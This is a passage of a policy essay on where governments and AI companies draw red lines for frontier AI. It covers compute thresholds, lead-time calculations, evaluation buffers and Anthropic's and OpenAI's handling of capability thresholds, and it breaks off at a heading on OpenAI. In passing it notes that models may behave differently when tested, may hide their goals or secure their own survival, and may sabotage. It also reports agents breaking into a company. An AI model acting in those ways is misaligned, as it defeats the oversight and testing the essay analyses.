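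The dialogue and the channel could force the two sides to settle some definitions, even though neither prohibits anything. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. A red line would need similar reporting and a similar threshold, so this work would be useful even if the talks never lead to a ban.

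Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced what sounded like a new red line in a television interview. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

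A rule on any military decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a rule on major actions might cover only the start of an offensive. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as major or how the understanding would work. The Chinese account is also more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. Until Beijing confirms a military rule, Bessent's interview is weak evidence that one exists.

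American policy on wider agreements is unclear. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. But he also reportedly told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, a remark repeated in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These positions are compatible if he wants each country to make its own rules, or the United States and China to make rules together without other countries.

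*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November France announced a joint text with other governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The companies promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, who took part, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Such differences would make it harder to hold every developer to the same limits.

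By late November, governments had not come close to meeting the Global Call's end-of-2026 deadline. They had not agreed on a list of prohibitions for advanced AI, a way to verify compliance or a body to enforce the list. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general had asked for safeguards by late 2027.

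Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Events in 2026 give this some support. Hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September the two leading AI powers had agreed to set up an incident channel. The break-in was serious, but the damage was repairable. If rivals need a much worse event before they accept a prohibition, they may accept it only after the harm it was meant to prevent.

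## How far before the harm to draw the line

If governments accept a prohibition only after a disaster, it can prevent only later ones. To prevent the first, they have to draw the line at an earlier step. Suppose the disaster is an AI agent shutting down a power grid. A company trains a large model, which turns out to be able to break into well-defended networks. During a test, the model enters a simulated server that was off limits. After release, it enters a real company's server. Later it gets into a grid's control system, and hospitals lose power. A government could draw the line at any of these steps.

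| Where the line sits | Example | Clarity | Ease of checking | Lead time | Closeness to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Very high, because it is a number | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for small or scattered ones | Months to years | Far. Most models over the line may be harmless |
| Capability | Able to break into well-defended networks | Moderate. Depends on the task, tools and pass mark | Needs extensive access, and a failed test proves little | Months, if capability grows steadily | Nearer, though the model may never use the ability |
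| Behaviour in tests | Enters a forbidden server in a simulation | High once someone has specified the test | Repeatable, but models may behave differently when tested | Weeks or months, or none if people already use the model | Close |
| Behaviour in the world | Enters a real company's server | High, apart from disputes over permission | Depends on logs and on the victim noticing | Days or none | Very close, and often a small harm already |
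| Harm | Hospitals lose power | High | Damage is easy to see, but its cause may not be | None | The danger itself |

Lead time gets shorter further down the table, but clarity doesn't follow the same order. Training compute and dead power lines are both easy to recognise. Capability is the hardest to define, but many people would most like to draw the red line there because it is closely related to the danger and still leaves some time.

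The steps towards harm may not come one at a time. If a model behaves well in every test, its first violation could be a serious one in the real world, and a red line on behaviour would then give no warning. Experts at The Future Society's meeting were particularly worried about this with deception. They said that once a system can hide its goals or secure its own survival, the chance to intervene could quickly disappear.

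Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should act before a dangerous capability exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett points out that nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments would therefore have to monitor small groups of chips as well as large data centres, possibly for as long as the model remained dangerous.

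Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. But his argument also applies to less drastic policies. Karnofsky's tripwires let a developer keep a dangerous model if the developer can store the weights securely and prevent misuse. A line on capability may be early enough if outsiders can trust that security, but otherwise the line has to come before training.

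### Training compute as an early line

Lines drawn on inputs usually limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law later that year. These thresholds only trigger duties, but a treaty banning training runs above a similar threshold would make it a red line.

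A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross such a line, without anyone having to agree on what the model can do. If it has 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it will pass 10²⁵ operations after 12 days and 10²⁶ after 116. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as the trigger for a pause because it is objective and allows early intervention, whereas evaluations can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that many criticisms of compute thresholds are reasonable, but concludes that lawmakers use them mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems beforehand.

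Compute is a crude measure of danger, though. A developer can make a model more capable by improving its data or design without using more operations. Some subjects are also more dangerous than others. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Choosing the number is also hard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three positions, using figures from March 2025. A threshold above the current frontier (10²⁶ operations) would apply to models whose new capabilities are hard to predict. A threshold at the frontier (10²⁵) would apply to models that may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier (10²⁴) is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily.

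The largest training runs soon exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that spending on frontier training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the number of operations a dollar buys by a factor of 1.37. Together, these rates imply that the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of about 4.8 a year. At that rate, developers would reach a threshold set at ten times the compute of the current largest run in about 18 months.

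Algorithmic progress also makes a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations to become dangerous today. 10²⁵ operations will be enough after about 25 months if the requirement falls threefold each year, or after less than seven months if it falls sixtyfold. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would then let a developer build the dangerous model with a tenth of the compute the ban allows.

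Meanwhile, a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then. False alarms and missed crossings can therefore both become more common, even though the threshold remains just as clear.

Some capable models are built without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that all the existing thresholds it reviewed count training compute, and that none creates a duty based on inference, the computing a model does when people use it. It lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The last needs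 no extra training. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it based on evaluations. But the panel would then have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them, and the compute threshold was supposed to make those decisions unnecessary. Under a treaty, rival states might also have to agree on every reduction.

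Barnett would slow the erosion by restricting research that makes training more efficient. He thinks governments would probably need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Policing what researchers study is much more intrusive than counting chips, and I expect many governments that accept a compute limit to reject limits on research.

A compute line may also give less warning than it appears to. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calculates that, at current rates of progress, a developer gains little from a training run longer than about 4.5 months, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake it. So a regulator who first hears of a run when it starts has at most about 4.5 months before training ends. Requiring companies to register when they order the chips would give more warning.

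Progress would be slower under a strict treaty, which would make longer training runs worthwhile. If hardware and software improved at less than a quarter of the current rate and investment grew only as fast as the economy, the limit on a worthwhile run would rise to about two years. Inspectors would then have more time to find a secret run, but a cheater could also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer.

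### Enough time to respond

Wherever the line is, it gives useful warning only if

lead time > detection time + decision time + response time.

Detection time is the time between the crossing of a red line and somebody who can act learning of it. If a company tests its models every three months, detection alone could take almost that long. A company's board might then decide what to do within days, while a group of governments could take years. Response time includes the time needed to secure the weights, prepare defences or bring a treaty into force.

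Governments can decide faster by agreeing on the response in advance. Participants in The Future Society's discussion suggested capability milestones that would automatically trigger stricter limits. Agreeing in advance wouldn't shorten the time needed to carry out the response if the necessary safeguards didn't exist yet.

Nuclear inspectors have long used an explicit version of this reasoning. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

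The IAEA also has timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The differences reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

Even so, the goals don't always satisfy the lead-time condition. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so it could finish before inspectors with a one-month goal noticed anything. The goals also cover only detection, and governments need more time after that to decide and respond.

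American negotiators took all three into account in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to be at least a year. They thought that would be long enough to discover a violation and respond with sanctions or, if necessary, force. They put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The deal lengthened it by limiting Iran to about 5,000 operating centrifuges for enrichment and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Iran would then have needed more time to build the bomb itself, which gave the negotiators an extra margin.

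The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Inspectors reported the first breaches quickly, but sanctions and negotiations failed to restore the limits. In July 2024 the American secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's enrichment sites until June 2025. Early detection was of limited use because governments took so long to find a response.

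Engineers can calculate breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium. A much rougher calculation is possible for AI if capability grows exponentially. If capability doubles every *D* months, and detection, decision and response take *R* months in total, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*) in that time. The line must then be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^(*R*/*D*).

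METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known estimates of *D*. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their METR colleagues (2025) timed experts on research and software tasks and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a later METR estimate of about 4.2 months since late 2024.

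The table shows how many times lower than the dangerous level the line would have to be. The doubling times come from measurements, with 4.2 months rounded to four, but the response times are illustrative.

| Doubling time | 3-month response | 12-month response | 30-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3 times | 20 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 180 times |
| 89 days | 2 times | 17 times | 1,200 times |

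Negotiators of the Iran deal wanted a breakout time of at least twelve months. A fast treaty takes about thirty months. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that the horizon doubles every four months. If the response takes 12 months, the line has to be at 20 hours. If it takes 30 months, the line has to be at 53 minutes. METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes. Governments that needed a treaty would therefore have had to start work on it when AI could do about an hour's work, long before most people would have seen a reason to.

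The 160-hour figure is invented, and nobody knows what time horizon would be dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so results on them may be a poor guide to what a model can do with weapons or manipulation. The doubling times are also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, and it gives none for the 89-day figure. METR measured how long people take on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

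Estimates of *D* can also change faster than regulators can move a line. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. A regulator that wanted 12 months to respond would have set the line a factor of 2.8 below the dangerous level using the November estimate, and a factor of 5.9 below it using the February estimate. It would have had to halve the permitted level after three months, while the models were improving rapidly.

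Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found somewhat slower growth in a similar area when it tested models with the help of ten security professionals. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With 12 months to respond, the more recent figure would put the line at about a quarter of the dangerous level.

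It may also be hard to measure whether a model has crossed a line set close to the danger. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber tests. When models can do nearly everything in a test, researchers can't tell how much more the models could do. To use a line at 20 or 160 hours, researchers would first have to create enough tasks of that length and measure how long people take to finish them.

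The formula's most doubtful assumption is that capability grows smoothly. A new model ten times as capable as the last could pass both a line set at one-eighth of the dangerous level and the dangerous level itself in one step.

### Karnofsky's buffer

Companies can allow for some of this uncertainty by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, a buffer described in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper. The buffer gives some warning because most tests are easier than the dangerous task itself.

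Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a safety margin in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It planned to repeat the tests each time effective compute grew fourfold.

In the worst case, a model would be just short of the trigger at one test and have used four times as much effective compute by the next, putting it at two-thirds of the dangerous level. Effective compute could still grow by half before the model became dangerous, so the company could finish its evaluation while training continued.

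That margin may not last long. The growth rates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* include a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, so effective compute at the frontier grows about 14-fold a year. At that rate, the full sixfold buffer lasts about eight months, but the margin left in the worst case lasts only eight weeks. Testing more often would help. OpenAI's early framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, which with a sixfold buffer would leave almost five months in the worst case.

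Eight weeks might be enough for written questions, but probably not for the laboratory experiments that Karnofsky considers most informative. In his example of a weapons threat, an amateur has perhaps six months to make a weapon, and even a shortened version of the experiment could easily take longer than eight weeks. A company using it would need a larger buffer or would have to pause training until it had the result.

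A larger buffer also makes it more likely that a company must act on ambiguous evidence. Karnofsky expects that as models improve, easy tests will provide neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger. Someone who wants to continue can then argue that the model has only passed easy tests, and opponents can reply that the buffer exists for this situation. Companies have since faced this choice with their own thresholds. They are more likely to stop if they wrote down the rule before they had a valuable model to release.

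### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

How large a buffer is worth having depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *C*_early be the cost of acting when there is no danger, and *C*_late the cost of failing to act when there is. If the probability of danger is *p*, acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *C*_late is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_early. Rearranging this gives

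*p* > *C*_early / (*C*_early + *C*_late).

If acting too late costs 100 times as much as acting too early, a regulator should act when the probability of danger is above about 1 per cent. This would be the ratio if acting too early caused a delay costing $1 billion and acting too late allowed the $100 billion catastrophe in Karnofsky's criteria. The 1 per cent threshold assumes that acting in time prevents all the damage. If it prevents only half, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent.

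A regulator that always acts when the probability of danger is 1 per cent will raise about 99 false alarms for every real danger. Given these costs, that is still the right policy, but the regulator would probably lose its powers after the first dozen false alarms. Opponents of early lines argue that false alarms destroy credibility, so people will ignore the warning when the danger is real.

Segerie, the Global Call organiser, takes this objection seriously and gives GPT-2 as an example. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Segerie thinks a ban on models as capable as GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, and he doesn't want to "cry wolf too soon". But he thinks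 OpenAI's caution was very reasonable given what people knew at the time.

Those views are consistent, because a decision can be reasonable and still turn out to be a false alarm. OpenAI also delayed the model for only nine months. A permanent ban on GPT-3-level models would have been much more harmful, because it would also have blocked everything built since.

A regulator can include the credibility objection in the decision rule as an extra loss from acting early. Suppose *C*_early is 1 and *C*_late is 100. There is a 20 per cent chance that a real warning will come later, and one false alarm makes governments 5 percentage points less likely to heed it. The false alarm then adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1, so the regulator should act when the probability of danger reaches about 2 per cent instead of 1. If the false alarm makes governments 50 points less likely to heed the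 real warning, the threshold rises to about 10 per cent. Credibility is therefore a good reason to ask for more evidence, but even this severe loss wouldn't justify waiting until danger was more likely than not.

Despite the example of GPT-2, Segerie argues that any useful red line must come before the point of no return. He does not expect a sudden change between today's models and superintelligence, or a major accident that warns everyone in time, so people might pass that point without realising it.

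Barnett agrees that there may be no reliable sign beforehand. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off a dangerous chain of AI research without human help. He therefore recommends acting early with fairly cheap measures that keep later restrictions possible, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities.

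The advice to draw the line before the point of no return is not very helpful on its own if nobody can locate that point. Barnett's ranking of developments by how hard they are to reverse is easier to use. Governments might regain control if somebody defeated a chip-monitoring system, but they could almost never recover every copy of a released model or make researchers forget a more efficient training method. The earliest lines should cover irreversible steps like these, which officials can often recognise before anyone takes them, even if they don't know whether the steps will lead to disaster.

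AI progress has outpaced some forecasts, which is another reason to draw the line early. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes a set of competition mathematics problems whose creators thought AI would need new breakthroughs to match people. Scores soon rose far beyond the most aggressive predictions in a forecasting contest, with only minor changes to how developers trained and used models. In early 2023, an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably get an A in his exam before 2029, and he conceded three months later. Karnofsky warns that if policymakers wait until they understand the risks well, the chance of catastrophe may already be too high.

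In these cases, people underestimated how quickly AI would gain capabilities. GPT-2 shows that people can also overestimate how much harm a capability will do. A few examples can't settle which error is more common, but both can happen at once. A regulator may be right that a capability is coming soon and wrong that it is dangerous, so it needs to estimate separately when the capability will arrive and how much harm it will do.

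A regulator can combine the decision rule and the lead-time formula to do this. Suppose its best guess is that danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, but it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that danger begins at 16 hours or less. If time horizons double every four months and a response takes 12 months, the line has to be at one-eighth of the horizon where danger begins. The regulator's best guess would put the line at 20 hours. But if acting late is 100 times worse than acting early, it should use the 16-hour figure, which puts the line at two hours.

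METR's estimate for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is 121 minutes, so o3 would have crossed the two-hour line. People used it widely without causing a catastrophe. If crossing the line had required only a few weeks of extra testing and better protection of the model's weights, the false alarm would have been a minor burden. A permanent ban would have been a far greater burden, so justifying one at the same line would have required much stronger evidence of danger.

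## What happened when models approached companies' own thresholds

Since 2025, several AI models have approached or crossed thresholds that their developers set. Most of these thresholds are tripwires rather than red lines, because the company may continue once it has the right safeguards. These cases still show how well a capability threshold works when the evidence is incomplete and the model is worth a lot of money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained their decisions publicly.

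| Threshold | Date | What the company knew | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helping people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons | May 2025 | It could not show that the risk was low, or that it was high | Activated the safeguards |
| Anthropic: doing all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | February 2026 | It judged that its newest model fell short, but found this increasingly hard to establish | Replaced the threshold with a higher one two weeks later |
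| OpenAI: removing the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | February 2026 | It could not rule out a crossing | Released the model with the safeguards |
| OpenAI: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | August and September 2026 | It suspected a crossing on 7 August and confirmed it on 1 September | Paused some of the work, then began a restricted release |

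### Tests that showed neither safety nor danger

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, the third safety level in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, starting with the model Claude Opus 4. This level is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, and better protected the model's weights against theft.

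Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a strong case that the model was safe, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company lost its best argument that the risk was low, but the results were only weak evidence of danger.

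The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to leave time for harder tests. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 it had found that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed around this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict with confidence how far a model was from the threshold. It relied partly on "rough predictions" instead. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

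Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but it doesn't name the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which resembles the limit eval that Karnofsky proposed for biological weapons.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with 39 four-hour sessions available over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from, and the models had no safety classifiers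 that might have blocked useful answers.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

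Other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

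So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 650 people, more than four times as many as they had.

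A developer could not build a convincing safety case on this result. The models do not appear to have crossed a line that requires AI to improve novices' success rate, but the data do not rule out an improvement large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk. The work was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, but more skilled users might have got more out of the same models.

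The models were also out of date by the time the results came out. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and participants had gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks earlier and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days earlier. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If capability doubled every four months, in line with METR's later estimates for software tasks, it would have grown almost fourfold between the first session and the paper. Laboratory skills may not improve at the same rate, but a company that waited for such a trial would probably use up most of its lead time on detection.

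Activating ASL-3 without proof seems like the right decision, because Anthropic could do it alone and considered the burden reasonable, so a false alarm would have done limited harm. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act, but the same ambiguous evidence did little to persuade anyone else, and Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made for a weak public case. Rivals are unlikely to accept a burdensome restriction because a developer is unsure whether a model is dangerous.

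### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development or delaying release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic still commits to maintaining the ASL-3 safeguards, but stronger measures, such as protecting model weights against theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic will now adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

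Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports also cover internal models if Anthropic thinks they pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

Ambiguous tests were only one of Anthropic's reasons. It also expected competitors to continue if it paused. It argued that less careful developers might then take the lead, and that it would be less able to do safety research and influence policy. It had expected governments to respond as the risks became clearer, but found that they increasingly prioritised competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible without government help. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that no company could yet protect its model weights against the most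 capable state attackers.

Karnofsky, whose tripwires would have required strong safeguards at similar thresholds, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He says the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced Anthropic to stop work for years, with little obvious benefit to the public if its rivals carried on. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities.

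This pressure is worrying because the more a decision depends on judgement, the more its consequences can influence it. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is an example. At the time, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

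The decision rule for early and late mistakes can be adapted to show how strong the pressure might be. That rule counted the losses to everyone. A company bears most of the cost of its own delay, but perhaps only a share *s* of the damage from a catastrophe. If rivals continue, its pause may also prevent only a fraction *f* of the damage. If the company considers only its own losses, it should pause when

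*p* > *C*_early / (*C*_early + *s* × *f* × *C*_late).

Suppose again that acting too late is 100 times as harmful as acting too early, so that a regulator should act once the probability of catastrophe reaches about 1 per cent. A company that bears 1 per cent of the damage would wait until the probability reached 50 per cent, even if its pause would prevent the catastrophe entirely. A company that cared about all the damage, but could prevent only 5 per cent of it by pausing, would wait until about 17 per cent. If pausing alone made a catastrophe more likely by helping a reckless rival, no probability would justify it.

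Anthropic's argument about competitors concerns *f*, so it would apply even to a charity. The temptation not to declare that a threshold has been crossed comes mostly from a low *s*. A low *f* and a low *s* both make pausing less attractive, so outsiders can't easily tell which is behind a company's decision. A law that bound every developer would raise *f*, and giving the decision to an independent body would deal with the low *s*.

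### Did the line move because it was about to bind?

Karnofsky mainly defends the change by arguing that companies don't know enough about the future to choose good binding commitments years in advance. A bad commitment can divert safety staff to work that does little good, or encourage people to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. In his experience, targets worked best when they were ambitious but achievable. He thinks Anthropic made its models much more resistant to misuse for weapons because the policy set such a target, whereas the goals for the next level were too far out of reach to give staff much useful direction.

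He also now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. There may be a long period when a company can't show that its model is safe and can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. He expects that a company pausing alone during that period would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

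Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who once rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some people had accepted Anthropic taking part in the AI race partly because they believed this.

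Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, which also included an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 goes further, because Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold.

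Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but he wants the company held to account for breaking it. Mowshowitz thinks admitting the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the commitment at the next release. They object that Anthropic gained trust from a commitment it later abandoned, so people have less reason to trust the next one.

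Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research institute GovAI, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused if necessary, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because relying on the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They had also doubted that it would ever pause.

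They still worry that a report admitting to high risk would not show, as credibly as a pause would have, that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023 may now weaken theirs without publishing more in return. Their third concern is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, while the policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

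Some of the timing supports the claim that Anthropic relaxed its red lines when they began to constrain it. In the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against any sophisticated insiders. The earlier standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two weeks after saying it was getting harder to rule out that a model could automate entry-level research, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year.

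Other evidence suggests otherwise. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Version 3.0 did not remove any safeguards already in use. Crossing the old threshold for entry-level research would not by itself have required a pause. Anthropic would only have had to document a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, and it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

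I think the critics are right about the result, though the evidence doesn't show bad faith. Anthropic changed the rule before it had to pause, but because it expected the rule to become too burdensome to keep. A competitor or government that had planned around Anthropic's promise would be in much the same position whatever the motive. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

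### OpenAI's Critical model

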